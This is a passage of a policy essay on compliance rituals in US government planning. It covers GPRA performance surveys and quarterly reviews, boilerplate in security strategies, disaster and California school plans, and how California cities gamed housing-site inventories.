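The figures for particular tasks understate GPRA's effect a little, because they cover only managers who had measures, and more managers had them in 2013 than in 1997. If half of those with measures had used them for some task in both years, the share of all managers doing so would still have risen from 38 to about 42 percent. But managers were describing their own behaviour to an auditor, and may have been reluctant to admit ignoring the evidence. The questions also cover performance information in general, so a manager who checks a weekly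 backlog report counts as a user even if they never open the strategic plan.

Some managers had good reason not to rely on their figures. In 2013 only 36 percent of managers said they had enough information about the validity of the data they used to make decisions. In March that year GAO told Congress that the Veterans Health Administration's figures on how long patients waited for appointments were unreliable, partly because of the agency's scheduling policies. A manager who ignored those figures out of distrust would have been right to do so, but would have lowered the government's score on the index.

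Agencies that used the information faithfully could still fail to meet their goals. In 2013 the White House's drug policy office and the agencies it worked with reported that they were on track with most of the actions in the 2010 National Drug Control Strategy, but GAO found that they had made no progress towards most of the strategy's goals. Bromley and Powell describe this gap between following a policy and achieving its purpose, and the gap doesn't make the strategy a ritual.

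The latest of these surveys, reported in GAO's *Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2021), is more encouraging. The index was 3.64 in 2020, significantly above every earlier score, and had risen at 16 of the 24 agencies since 2017. The average manager's answer was a little over halfway between "moderate" and "great". At NASA, whose projects had a history of delays and rising costs, managers had begun putting project data into a central store that the agency's leaders reviewed.

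It is hard to tell what caused this increase or how much of it will last. A law passed in late 2018 had required agencies to plan how they would gather and use evidence. Managers also answered the survey between July and December 2020, when the pandemic had given many of them new reasons to look at data. The response rate had fallen from 67 to 56 percent since 2017, so the score may have risen partly because less interested managers didn't reply. A second survey with a similar result would settle some of these doubts, but GAO's *Federal Programs* (2026) was still citing the 2020 survey in July 2026.

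### Consultation with Congress

GPRA was also supposed to help Congress, which sets agency budgets. If legislators had asked about the goals when funding agencies, managers would have had a strong reason to take them seriously. In 1997 officials at some agencies told GAO that Congress seldom asked how they were carrying out the act. Freeman and Antonelli quote one federal manager as saying, "Nobody seems to care as long as we spend the money."

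Sixteen years later, GAO found little evidence that agencies and Congress had held meaningful consultations about strategic plans or priority goals. In April 2013 it recommended that OMB make agencies describe how they had used what Congress told them. According to GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2025), OMB did this in August 2024 by adding a section on congressional consultations to a reporting template, which closed the recommendation. The section could prompt an agency to have a real conversation with a committee, but an official could also fill it in after sending one email that got no reply.

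Part of the problem may be that legislators had little use for evidence of whether programmes worked. A member of Congress who supports a programme because it brings jobs to the district gains nothing from proof that it doesn't work. *Can Government Learn*, a commentary by the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, cites a warning, reported years earlier by the Congressional Research Service, that the act would remain "largely a paper exercise" unless results had more influence on funding. Schick had given much the same reason for the failure of PPBS.

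GAO found that most of the agencies' first yearly performance plans, for fiscal year 1999, did not show how a programme's money would be divided among its performance goals. Later plans improved on this, so legislators who wanted to could at least begin to link money to results.

### Managers who took part

GAO's averages combine managers who worked on the plans with managers who had hardly heard of them, so they can't show whether GPRA's own procedures affected anyone. In *Does Involvement in Performance Reforms Encourage Performance Information Use?*, Donald Moynihan and Stéphane Lavertu (2012) used two surveys of federal managers to test whether those who were more involved in the procedures also used performance information more.

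They looked at two reforms, GPRA and the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART). OMB used PART under President George W. Bush to rate the effectiveness of individual programmes. They distinguished between purposeful use of performance data, in which a manager uses the data to improve how a programme runs or to move money, and passive use, in which a manager does what the reform asks by creating and refining the data.

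Brookings' *Do Performance Reforms Change How Federal Managers Manage* finds that involvement in either reform generally had little direct effect on purposeful use. The reforms were most effective at encouraging passive use. In other words, taking part in GPRA led managers to work on measures and documents, but mostly did not change how they ran their programmes. That very nearly fits the definition of a compliance ritual, although the managers may have worked hard and sincerely on the measures.

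Another of their results is relevant to who should enforce such laws. Where managers reported more attention from OMB, they reported using performance information less to solve problems and manage staff. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2011), a research centre funded by IBM, suggests in its summary of the study that OMB's focus on compliance may have reduced managers' use of the information. But OMB may also have paid most attention to programmes that were already in trouble, in which case its attention would be a result of poor management. Because the survey recorded OMB's attention and managers' use of information at the same time, it can't easily separate these explanations.

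### Priority goals and quarterly reviews

Congress amended GPRA with the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010, which President Obama signed in January 2011. Agencies still had to write their strategic plans, yearly plans and reports. Every two years, the heads of the larger agencies also had to choose a few priority goals and put a named official in charge of each. At least once a quarter, each agency's leaders had to meet to review the data on those goals and decide what to do next. OMB had to set goals that cut across agencies and publish progress on a website, Performance.gov.

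The quarterly review was the biggest change from the 1993 act. A manager whose figures were bad now had to explain them to a superior who could act on them. That gave analysis a role in decisions, which Schick thought it had lacked under PPBS.

One review at the Treasury led to a decision that passes the counterfactual test, by the department's own account. While preparing for a session with the US Mint, the deputy secretary noticed that the Mint was making 400 million new $1 coins a year. The Federal Reserve already had 1.4 billion in storage, which it expected to last more than a decade. The Mint didn't pay to store the surplus, so it had no reason to stop. The deputy secretary ordered a study of the full cost, and the Treasury secretary then ended production of the coins for circulation. This saved an estimated $50 million, though GAO thought the government would save more in the long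 run by replacing $1 notes with coins. The Treasury officials who gave GAO this account had an interest in making the reviews look useful, but they could trace a specific decision to a specific meeting.

Agencies generally spoke well of the reviews. In a 2012 survey of performance officials at 24 agencies, 21 said that at least half of their reviews turned up something the agency could act on to improve. Three years later, nearly all of the 22 agencies that held reviews in person told GAO that the meetings had helped them progress on their priority goals. The people answering had often run the reviews themselves, so favorable answers were to be expected.

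The survey of ordinary managers is better evidence. GAO's *Managing for Results* (2018) found that managers whose programmes were more subject to reviews scored significantly higher on the index of performance information use, and the 2020 survey found the same. Moynihan and Kroll's *Performance Management Routines That Work?* (2016) applied a stricter test to GAO's 2013 data. It found that managers who were more involved in the new routines reported using performance information more in substantive decisions. According to an earlier conference abstract, *A Performance Management Reform That Works?*, the analysis allowed for many other differences and compared managers within the same agency, so an agency with better data or a keener leader could not produce the result by itself. Moynihan and Kroll wrote that their analysis "offers reason for optimism" (quoted in IBM Center for The Business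 of Government, 2016).

One objection is that agencies choose their most important goals for review, and those programmes may already have had better data and more attention from leaders. Another is that the same person answers both sets of questions, so a manager enthusiastic about performance data might give high scores for everything. The earlier study by Moynihan and his co-author partly answers the second objection. It used essentially the same method on GPRA and PART and found little effect on purposeful use, even though enthusiastic managers could have inflated those scores too. So the difference between the old procedures and the new ones is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

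Reviews could have changed decisions in the programmes they reached and still left the government-wide average flat until 2017, because most managers had nothing to do with them. In the 2013 survey, 66 percent were not familiar with their agency's quarterly reviews, and only 12 percent were very familiar. If reviews had raised the scores of that 12 percent by half a point each, the government-wide average would have risen by just 0.06 points, which is hard to distinguish from sampling error.

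The 2010 act also produced new paperwork that nobody seems to have relied on. In February 2012 OMB listed tax breaks among the measures contributing to its energy efficiency goal. By December it had deleted them all, including a $780 million credit for home improvements, while highlighting a $68 million spending programme with much the same purpose. OMB staff told GAO that the deletion was an oversight and that they would correct it in June 2013, but the page had still not changed on 19 June. An official using the list to decide how the government should save energy would probably have noticed that a credit more than ten times the size of the highlighted programme was missing.

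### Empty at first, then a partial recovery

Defenders of GPRA argue that it is unfair to judge the act's early years by its effect on decisions, because agencies first had to learn to measure. GAO broadly took this view in its ten-year review in 2004, calling the act a "solid foundation". It compared six agencies' then-current plans with their first ones and found that the goals had become easier to quantify and more focused on results. The newer plans generally discussed five of the six required elements well enough. The exception was programme evaluation, where agencies listed the studies they planned but generally did not explain how these would change their goals.

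This defence is partly right. A quarterly review needs figures to discuss, and before GPRA few agencies had good information on results across their whole organisation. The later reforms would have been harder without more than a decade of practice in setting goals. But the Mint would have counted its coins whatever the law required. The Treasury had lacked an occasion for a senior official to compare two numbers that already existed, and GPRA did not require one until the 2010 reform.

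In 2003 only 23 percent of federal managers agreed to at least a moderate extent that GPRA had improved their agency's ability to deliver results to the public. The act also required OMB to prepare a performance plan for the whole government, but OMB had not issued a separate one since 1999. It told GAO that the president's budget served the purpose. While it was concentrating on PART, OMB also gave agencies much less guidance on GPRA for the 2005 budget than it had in earlier years.

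The planning required by the 1993 act therefore seems to have been empty from the start for most of the managers it was meant to influence. If it had decayed into ritual, the plans would have changed more decisions in some earlier period, and there's little sign of that. Reported use was no higher in 2000 or 2007 than at the 1997 baseline. Over the same period the plans became more complete and the measures more numerous, so an auditor who read only the plans would have seen steady improvement. Some plans surely influenced decisions in ways the surveys were too coarse to detect, but the overall effect was small.

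A partial recovery began in 2011, concentrated in the programmes that leaders reviewed, and the 2020 survey suggests that it may have spread. By July 2025, agencies had also fully carried out 51 of the 53 recommendations that GAO had made to them about the 2010 act. But GAO reported in July 2026 that many federal programmes still lacked clear goals or the data to assess their progress.

The recovery also depends on leaders who want the reviews. In 2012 OMB told agencies to hold a broader review of their strategic goals every year, and in December 2024 Congress made these reviews a legal requirement. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2026) examined four agencies for 2025, the first year of the new requirement and of a new administration. The State Department, the Treasury and the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, did not hold a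 review. State said it had been busy restructuring. The Treasury instead consulted about 80 of its leaders on the goals for its next strategic plan, which may have been a reasonable substitute. GSA officials said OMB had told them not to do the review, but they provided no document showing this.

The Department of Homeland Security did hold its review. Its staff began preparing in autumn 2024, before the law passed, and finished in the spring, before OMB updated its guidance, so they were apparently continuing an established habit. Officials there said the review had informed decisions about resources. Four agencies are too few to show how common such habits are, but a check of paperwork alone would have wrongly ranked the Treasury above Homeland Security. By June 2026, the Treasury's written procedures fully covered 13 of the law's 15 requirements for a strategic review, and Homeland Security's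 fully covered 12.

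## Boilerplate in security strategies, disaster plans and school plans

When a law requires them to write a plan, even capable officials write objectives as vague as the Department of Veterans Affairs' "as appropriate", often for sensible reasons.

### Why required text becomes general

Officials have an incentive to be vague because they worry that critics will hold a precise promise against them, as critics did with the Labor Department's target for indictments. A regulator can weaken this incentive by making vagueness risky too. The news site LAist reported that state officials had again ruled that the Los Angeles school district was far too vague about how it used more than $1 billion meant for disadvantaged pupils.

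Text also becomes general when it has to suit several audiences. A president's security strategy is read in Congress, the Pentagon, and allied and hostile governments. A frank ranking of which allies matter least might help a budget committee, but no president would publish it. *Trends in the Structure and Content of California School Districts' Plans* (Arseo, Repetto and colleagues, 2022) describes how administrators often treated their school plans as technical tools for planning and budgeting, while community advocates wanted parents to be able to read them. An author with several audiences can write sentences that offend nobody, or add something for each audience and make the plan longer.

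Templates and consultants spread the same wording from one organisation to another. An official filling in a form to a deadline will probably start from last year's answers or a neighbour's. A consultant who writes plans for ten counties can write a paragraph once and use it in all of them. Software companies also sell help. In June 2026 Think Education (2026) launched an AI platform that it said would simplify preparing California's school plans.

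The way plans are reviewed also encourages boilerplate. A reviewer with 40 plans to approve and a list of required topics can quickly check that every topic has a heading. Judging whether the text suits the place takes local knowledge, and the reviewer might have to defend the verdict to a mayor who objects. Authors learn that a weak paragraph will pass if it has the right heading, and that even an excellent plan will be sent back if a heading is missing.

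Templates and consultants are the most likely of these pressures to produce copied text that a computer can detect. Copy detection can miss the effect of officials' nervousness, because a nervous official can write an original sentence that commits the agency to nothing.

### The National Security Strategy and the Quadrennial Defense Review

The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 requires the president to send Congress a national security strategy every year with the budget. A new president must also send one within 150 days of taking office. According to History News Network's *Did President Bush Have to Submit a National Security Strategy Report*, Congress wanted to fix what it saw as the executive branch's inability to form and communicate concrete medium- and long-term strategy. The strategy must therefore list aims and, under *50 U.S.C. § 3043*, assess whether the country has the capabilities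 to carry it out.

Presidents have often ignored the timetable. Reports frequently arrive late or not at all, according to the Department of Defense's historical page on the *National Security Strategy*. Barack Obama issued two in eight years, in 2010 and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2015 National Security Strategy* (2017). From 2001 to 2024, four presidents published six strategies, although the law required at least one a year. Each president's first strategy took between 11 and 21 months, against a limit of about five. The act sets no penalty for lateness, and Congress has much else to read, since the strategy is one of more than 2,000 reports that federal bodies must send it each year, according to the History News Network article.

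Critics complain about the content as well as the delays. The stated purpose of the 2015 strategy was to "set out the principles and priorities to guide the use of American power". It is hard to imagine an event that would show a president had broken a strategy written in such general terms. The Congressional Research Service raised questions for Congress about whether the strategies were doing what Congress intended, how much they helped Congress allocate resources, and whether the requirement should be repealed or changed. It did not accuse the strategies of being empty.

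No study appears to have measured how much wording successive strategies share, so the claim that they are boilerplate rests on readers' judgment. Most of those readers have seen only the public text. The law now calls for a classified report with an optional unclassified summary, so the classified version could be more specific than the published one.

Lee, Clark and Granieri (2022) defend the strategy in the US Army War College's online journal, calling it perhaps the most powerful single document for communicating the executive branch's vision to Congress. A very general text could do this. A strategy can show an ambassador that the president now cares more about Asia than about the Middle East, even if it doesn't name any programme that will lose money. But Congress also asked whether the country's capabilities matched its aims, and general language is least useful for answering that.

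Congress ordered the first Quadrennial Defense Review for 1997 and later required the Pentagon to repeat it every four years, examining what forces the country would need over the next two decades. The Pentagon kept to this schedule much better than the White House kept to its own, with further reviews in 2001, 2006, 2010 and 2014, but critics objected that the conclusions kept matching the department's existing budget. In 2006 Congress told the Pentagon not to limit its recommendations to what the president's budget could pay for. In 2010 an independent panel that Congress had set up still concluded that the reviews had come to explain and justify decisions already made.

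A review like that may contain no boilerplate. It can pass the breach test by giving exact numbers of ships and brigades, yet fail the counterfactual test because those numbers came from last year's budget. The Pentagon had a reasonable answer to part of the criticism, since a strategy that ignores money can't be carried out. But Congress had wanted an analysis that might change the budget, and a review that started with the budget could not provide one.

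Congress replaced the review after the 2014 edition with a National Defense Strategy, which is classified but has a public summary. Classification keeps the full text from hostile governments, which removes one reason to be vague. But it also prevents the public from checking whether the full text is any more specific than the review was. Under the EU's code, regulators similarly get the full AI framework, while the public gets a summary at most.

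### Disaster plans written for federal money

Under the Disaster Mitigation Act of 2000, a local government needs a hazard mitigation plan to qualify for federal money for reducing the damage from future disasters. The plan describes the floods, fires, earthquakes or storms that threaten the area and what the local government will do about them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must approve it. The rule took effect in November 2004, but *Local hazard mitigation plans* estimates that 67 percent of the country's active local governments still had no approved plan three years later.

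If FEMA rejects a government's plan, that government can lose access to the money. FEMA's reviewers used a form called the "Crosswalk", which listed the required elements. According to Frazier (2013), a plan had to document the planning process, assess the area's risks and vulnerability, set out goals and actions, and explain how the government would monitor and update it. A county could satisfy the item on goals with a promise that any county could make, such as reducing losses from flooding.

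Researchers check each plan against longer and more demanding lists of items, such as a map of the buildings at risk, a policy against building on the floodplain, or a named department and date for each action. They add up the items they find to score the plan's factual basis, policies, public involvement and so on. Many studies also distinguish between a plan's internal quality, such as whether its policies follow from its facts, and its fit with local conditions, where boilerplate should do worst.

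Ward Lyles of the University of Kansas and his colleagues used this kind of scoring to test whether plans in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina improved over time. They looked at public engagement, links to the government's other plans, and policies on land use and property protection. In an Association of American Universities account of the study, Lyles says the amount of hazard planning has grown enormously since 2000, but his answer on whether its quality has improved is "not really". He compares the plans to homework that could help students learn, "but sadly most just aim for the minimum standard to get by".

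That result is consistent with reviewers approving anything above a minimum, but it doesn't prove that the checklist caused it. Small counties may lack staff who know how to do more. Outside help varies too. Smith, Lyles and Berke (2013), in *The Role of Hazard Mitigation Planning in Building Local Capacity and Commitment*, compared how six states support local planning and concluded that the states put more into building local capacity than into direct assistance. Consultants can make up for missing staff, and their influence was one of three questions Lyles, Pennel and Riley (2024) examined in comparing local planning efforts.

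State governments also have to write hazard plans, and their risk assessments show more directly what a checklist can miss. *Evaluating the quality of state hazard mitigation plans* found that most states met a majority of FEMA's requirements. But only 27 state plans examined how either the hazard or people's vulnerability to it varied within the state, and only seven examined both. If one valley floods every ten years and the rest of the state never does, a plan that rates the state's flood risk as "moderate" covers the topic without showing where the risk is.

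These studies scored what the plans contained, and none measured copying. The claim that hazard plans are boilerplate therefore also depends on judgment, though the judgment is more systematic than in the complaints about the National Security Strategy. The scores share one weakness with FEMA's form, which is that a plan gets credit for a floodplain policy whether or not the council enforces it.

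### California's school plans

In 2013 California gave its school districts more freedom over state money by merging more than 40 separately controlled programmes into a single formula. The formula gives extra funds to districts that teach many children from low-income families, English learners or foster children. By 2018–19 these came to about $9 billion of the $62 billion distributed. In return, each district had to write a Local Control and Accountability Plan (LCAP) with the help of parents and the public. The three-year plan, updated annually, sets out the district's goals, actions and spending, and the county's education office has to approve it.

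Districts took their plans seriously at first. *Implementing Local Accountability in California's Schools* (Warren and Carrillo, 2015), a study of 25 districts in the first year, found that educators had worked hard on them.

Four years later, the California State Auditor's *K–12 Local Control Funding* (2019) examined three large districts and found that their plans ran to nearly 260, 320 and nearly 600 pages. Two sections with similar information took up 466 of the 592 pages in Oakland's plan, the longest. The auditor calculated that the plans could have been as much as 40 percent shorter without the duplication, which the state's template required.

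All 15 goals that the auditor reviewed were broad. The first goal of Clovis Unified, a district near Fresno, was to "Maximize achievement for ALL students". Under it the district listed 38 services over 76 pages, including cheaper tickets for school sports and performances. When it had to assess whether they had worked, it gave four overall results and credited them to "the effective implementation of Goal 1 actions and services". A parent couldn't use this to decide which of the 38 services the district should drop. Oakland did better in one place, reporting that students in its Pathways Program graduated at rates more than 25 percentage points above those of other students. More motivated students may have chosen the programme, but the claim was specific enough for a reader to dispute.

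Districts may spend the extra funds on services for everyone if they explain how those services are "principally directed" towards disadvantaged pupils. In 37 of 53 cases, the auditor couldn't tell from the plan whether the spending would mainly benefit those pupils. Clovis stated that six of the 11 services tested in its 2018–19 plan would be principally directed, but didn't explain how. The district blamed vague regulations, with some justification. When ruling on complaints from the public, the state education department had said that such statements weren't enough, but it hadn't put that advice in the template's instructions.

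The county offices approved these plans, and the three offices the auditor visited had done everything the law required. They had to check only whether a plan followed the template, whether the district could afford it, and whether it obeyed the rules on the extra funds. They did not have to check whether a goal meant anything. Alameda County's office chose to also check whether a plan was readable and thoughtfully explained how its services met pupils' needs.

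Arseo and colleagues counted the words in the section of their plans where districts explain how they will help disadvantaged pupils. The average rose from roughly 250 words in 2014–15 to about 1,250 in 2021–22. The number of different words grew much more slowly, from about 117 to 322, so districts were repeating themselves more. Many of their most frequent words also appeared in the template's instructions. Arseo and colleagues suggest that administrators may have been treating the plan as bureaucratic compliance.

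Their evidence for this is suggestive at best. Any long text repeats more of its words than a short one, because writers run out of new ones, so the growing repetition could be a side effect of length. Some of the extra length may even have been an improvement, with districts giving explanations they had previously left out. In late 2019 the auditor told the state to demand clearer needs, goals and descriptions of services, and the largest jump came in 2021–22.

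The state also asked for much more. Willis (2026), in *The Weight of Good Intentions*, a draft research brief, found that the template and its instructions grew from 4,102 words to 23,083 in ten years, while major requirements rose from 11 to 48. Brooks Allen, who directs the State Board of Education, told legislators in *Coherence in Education Finance and Planning* (2026) that the state had revised the template seven times in about a decade. Many of the changes were reasonable individually, Allen said, but pressure to make the plan a "one-stop shop" had left many plans so long that districts could end up writing them mainly for compliance.

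School administrators see some value in the plans. In a survey from late 2025, they strongly agreed that the plan had become too big to manage (4.30 on a scale from 1 to 5) and tended to doubt that it influenced student outcomes (2.63), but they agreed moderately that it was guiding or strategic (3.43). Willis and Loeb (2026), in *The Hidden, Guiding Hand of Compliance in California Public Schools*, used the same survey and found that administrators often saw the plan as relevant to governing their districts despite the considerable friction it caused. Only 12 percent of the roughly 7,500 people invited completed the survey, and those most annoyed by paperwork may have been the most likely to respond. Even so, their answers don't describe a pure compliance ritual, because a plan can guide some decisions even if hundreds of its pages are never used for that purpose.

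The law that requires the plans keeps limiting attempts to shorten them. In September 2026 the State Board discussed removing some fields from the template and capping the number of pages or words, according to CSBA's *State Board of Education takes deep dive into LCAP and assessment use* (2026). CSBA, which represents school boards, objected that a cap would trap districts unless the state also cut what they had to disclose. The board's vice president said the board could only "tweak around the edges". Its president expected the larger changes to need legislation before the next planning cycle in 2030. Legislators had meanwhile passed California State Assembly's *AB 2496* (2026), which would drop the plan's midyear update, and the bill reached the governor on 3 September.

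### Copied text, measured directly

The school plans are unusual because researchers have measured how much of their text is copied. Hibel and Beberman (2026), in *Assessing Local Control and Accountability Plans (LCAPs) Using Generative AI*, used software to extract the goals from nearly 2,200 plans for 2024–25. The plans contained 6,718 goals written by districts and charter schools (publicly funded schools that operate largely independently of districts), and 36.8 percent of those goals were exact or near-exact copies of a goal in someone else's plan.

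Most of this copying involved charter schools. In some charter school chains, more than 90 percent of the goals matched those of a sister school, presumably because a head office wrote them. In ordinary districts the rate was 17.8 percent. Of the 216 goals that ordinary districts shared word for word, 212 were shared only within a single county. Hibel and Beberman suspect that some county offices supply the wording. If so, the office that approves a plan may also have drafted part of it, which would make the plan awkward to reject.

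Copying did not reliably predict vagueness. At Green Dot, a charter chain, 91.8 percent of goals were copies, yet its goals were the longest and most measurable of any group, and half contained a numeric target. KIPP, another chain, copied about as much but had no numeric targets. In the Los Angeles area, 47 charter schools shared a goal that read only "Academic Excellence". After removing duplicates, Hibel and Beberman found a numeric target in only 7.9 percent of goals, so most districts that wrote their own goals also left out numbers. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the template has a separate place for measurable outcomes, where a district may put its targets.

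The use of numeric targets also varied with the kind of goal. Some districts must write goals for schools that receive extra "equity multiplier" money, and 42.6 percent of those goals included a numeric target. The state had asked for something narrower in these goals, which may have made it easier for districts that wrote vaguely elsewhere to be precise.

Researchers have also measured copying in environmental impact statements, which US agencies must write before they approve projects such as highways or dams. Scott, Marantz and Ulibarri (2022) compared 1,015 statements from 22 agencies in *Use of Boilerplate Language in Regulatory Documents*, using a method that finds matching passages even when a few words differ. They concluded that agencies' compliance was mostly more than a formality. They linked reused text to learning from one project to the next and to the breadth of projects an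 agency handles. An agency that approves many similar projects has good reason to reuse a sound description of the law or of how it measures noise.

Reuse is more worrying when the text describes a particular danger. A paragraph on landslides that is accurate for one pipeline's route could be badly wrong for another's. *Recycled text and risk communication in natural gas pipeline environmental impact assessments* (Hileman, Angst and colleagues, 2021) examined the assessments for 46 of the largest US gas pipelines.

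### When shared wording helps

Defenders of shared wording argue that it saves money and makes plans easier to compare. *Use of Boilerplate Language in Regulatory Documents* (Ulibarri, Marantz and Scott, 2019), an earlier version of the study of impact statements, cites research suggesting that standard text frees staff for other work. Whether the public gains depends on how staff use that time. A county that copies its description of state flood law can improve its plan by spending the saved week finding out which care homes stand on low ground. Copying the list of care homes as well would save another week but leave the county without a useful plan. Small districts probably have the most to gain, since they have few people to write plans, and a goal from the county office may be better than one they would have written themselves.

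Shared wording helps readers compare plans when it sets the question and each author supplies the answer. Suppose every county had to complete the sentence "If the river reaches 6 metres at the town bridge, water will enter __ homes." The plans would look nearly identical, and a state official could rank the counties by risk in an hour. Each county would also have a reason to check its figure, because it could turn out to be wrong. If every county instead writes that it "takes flood risk seriously", the official can still compare the plans easily but will learn nothing from them.

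The plans also have to be practical to compare. Allen told legislators that comparability was one purpose of California's school-plan template. But districts filled in a Word document and published it as a PDF, with tables that broke across pages and formatting that varied by district. For more than a decade, researchers comparing the plans mostly had to read small samples by hand, until Hibel and Beberman used AI models to turn the files into data.

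## Gaming in California's required housing plans

A plan full of specific facts has less room for boilerplate, but its author can still game it. California cities must write housing plans that list individual plots and state how many homes each could hold. For decades, many cities met this requirement by listing plots where nobody was likely to build.

### Gaming a target and gaming a plan

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, studied how managers in England's National Health Service responded to official targets. From 2001 the government published a yearly star rating for each health service organisation, which summed up about 50 kinds of target. Managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood describe three types of gaming that were already familiar from Soviet factories:

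- Ratchet effects arise when officials base next year's target on this year's result. A manager who beats the target easily will get a harder one, so it pays to hold back. A prudent Soviet director might exceed the plan by 5 percent, but never by 25.
- Threshold effects arise when everyone has the same target. Those below it have a reason to improve, but those above it can afford to slip back. An ambulance service that had to reach 75 percent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes gained nothing by reaching 90 percent.
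- Output distortion means hitting a target by neglecting something important that nobody measures. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Managers could also alter the records without improving the service. An official study found evidence that staff in a third of English ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Still, gaming and real improvement can happen together. Reported waiting times for hospital admission fell sharply in England, but generally not in the rest of the UK, which had no star ratings. Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how much of the English improvement was real, because nobody had audited the figures systematically.

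Gaming a plan is different from falsifying results because the reviewer has to judge the plan before anything has happened. A good auditor may catch a false record that an ambulance arrived within eight minutes. But if a city writes that a car park could become 80 flats, nobody can prove it wrong for years. The city can rely on optimistic assumptions without falsifying anything, and by the time they fail it will be writing its next plan. An AI developer has similar freedom when it predicts in its framework that a safeguard will hold against attackers who haven't tried it yet.

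### How the housing plans work

Since 1969, California has required cities and counties to plan for the housing needs of people at all income levels, according to the California State Auditor's *Increased Support Is Critical for Local Jurisdictions to Complete Timely Housing Plans* (2026). The plan is called a housing element, and most places must revise it every eight years. The fifth cycle began in 2013. Plans for the sixth were due between 2019 and early 2024, depending on the region.

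The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Do Communities Adequately Plan for Housing?* (2017) and later studies describe the process:

1. The state's housing department estimates how many new homes each region needs, for households at four levels of income.
2. A regional council, which elected officials from the region's own cities and counties govern, divides that number among them.
3. Each city draws up an inventory of sites. These are plots where its zoning rules allow homes and where it thinks developers might build, with the number of homes each could hold.
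4. If the sites hold too few homes, the city must commit to rezoning other land to make up the difference, usually within one to three years.
5. The housing department reviews the draft and decides whether it complies with state law. The city revises the plan if necessary and adopts it.

For example, a city allocated 1,000 homes might find sites for 700 under its existing zoning. It would then have to rezone land for the other 300, perhaps by allowing flats on a street of shops.

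The city doesn't have to build the homes or find anyone who will. But rezoning makes new buildings more likely, and in many cities voters don't want them. A city could comply without encouraging construction by finding room for another 300 homes on land that already had the right zoning, even if the land was unsuitable.

### Homes that existed only on paper

Some cities had an advantage before they listed any sites. Regional councils used to base allocations on growth projected from past growth. Monkkonen, Manville and colleagues (2023) point out in *California's Strengthened Housing Element Law* that an expensive city that had blocked new homes therefore got a low allocation. In the fifth cycle, Beverly Hills, a rich city of about 30,000 people near the main job centres of Los Angeles, had to plan for three homes. Coachella, a poorer city of about 40,000 people far out in the desert, had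 to plan for 6,771. This worked like a ratchet effect, although Beverly Hills probably kept buildings out for reasons other than getting a low allocation next time.

Cities could also game the inventories. Monkkonen and colleagues report that cities listed sites with recently built shops or offices, extremely steep slopes and, in one case, a city hall. They leave open whether these entries were errors or lies.

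Cities could get away with weak sites because the plans effectively treated every site as certain to become housing. Kapur, Damerdji and colleagues (2021), in *What Gets Built on Sites That Cities "Make Available" for Housing?*, argue that a city should instead count the homes it can expect:

expected homes = homes the site would hold × probability that someone develops it in time

In their example, a site is zoned for 150 homes, but design rules make 100 a more realistic number. If the site has a 10 percent chance of being developed within eight years, the expected number is 100 × 0.10, or 10 homes.

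A city with an allocation of 1,000 homes could comply by listing ten such sites, since 10 × 100 is 1,000, but it should expect only 100 homes from them. It would need a hundred such sites to expect 1,000. If it replaced the ten sites with steep hillsides that each had a 1 percent chance of being developed, the expected number would fall to 10 homes, but the total in the plan would still be 1,000. A city that didn't want homes could therefore choose bad sites and still comply.

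The state had little chance of catching this gaming. In 2017 the housing department had seven staff to review plans from 58 counties and 482 cities, and Los Angeles alone had listed over 20,000 sites. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, reviewers could often only check that a city had followed basic procedures. About 80 percent of plans passed.

The penalties were also weak. A city without an approved plan couldn't get certain housing grants, but these made up a very small share of local budgets. A court could suspend the city's power to issue building permits, but this did little to deter cities that didn't want anything built.

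### Did the plans affect construction?

*California's Housing Element Law* (Lewis, 2003) found no strong connection between cities' failure to comply with the law and building fewer homes. Between 1990 and 2000, the average non-compliant city's housing stock did not grow at a significantly different rate from the average compliant city's, according to the Public Policy Institute of California (2003), which published the study. Compliant cities did seem to build a larger share of apartments. At the start of 2003, 37 percent of cities were not complying.

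A follow-up study, *Can State Review of Local Planning Increase Housing Production?* (Lewis 2005), compared each city's compliance status in 1994 with the permits it issued over the next six years. It accounted for other differences between cities and found that compliance did not predict how many houses or apartments a city permitted. Both studies compared cities with one another, so they would have missed any effect the law had on all cities equally. But they show that the state's approval of a plan gave the public almost no information about whether homes would follow.

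A later study, *Evaluating California's Housing Element Law* (Ramsey-Musolf, 2016), reached a partly different conclusion, that compliant cities produced more low-income housing but less housing overall. Monkkonen and colleagues discount this line of research because it used small, nonrandom samples.

Kapur and colleagues matched the fifth-cycle site inventories of 97 cities in the San Francisco Bay Area to building permits from 2015 to 2019, then projected the results over the full eight-year cycle. They estimated that developers would build on about 9 percent of the listed sites. In 13 cities, developers hadn't built on any. Only 28 percent of the new homes in the region were on listed sites.

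Matching permits to plots of land is difficult because counties change the reference numbers when owners split or combine plots. Kapur and colleagues counted a permit as a match if it was within 25 feet of a listed site. Raising the limit to 100 feet increased the median city's rate only to 11 percent. Two of the four researchers volunteered for YIMBY Law, a group that sues cities for blocking housing, but the team published its data and code so others could check the result.

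The low rate doesn't prove that most cities were gaming the rules. Even honest planners would struggle to guess which owners will sell and which projects will make money. Any given plot is also unlikely to be developed. Kapur and colleagues cite a model of Los Angeles in which the average plot that the city was considering for its next plan had less than a 3 percent chance of development over eight years. The Bay Area's planners may have done about as well as anyone could, under rules that counted every site as if it would be developed, when a 9 percent rate was ordinary.

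The plans still failed at their main task, whatever the planners' motives. The median city was on course to permit almost 60 percent of the homes it had claimed room for, but mostly on land that its plan didn't list. The law also changed little in most cities. In the whole fifth cycle, cities and counties statewide committed to rezone land for only 35,430 homes, nearly half of them in three places far from major job centres.

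### The reforms

The legislature began to close these gaps in 2017. It changed the allocations, the proof cities must provide for their sites, and the consequences of not having an approved plan.

Regions now have to consider existing shortages, such as overcrowding, as well as future growth, and a city can no longer cite its past failure to build to argue for a lower allocation. The statewide total rose from about 1 million homes in the fifth cycle to 2.5 million in the sixth. Beverly Hills's allocation rose from 3 homes to 3,104, while Coachella's rose from 6,771 to 7,886.

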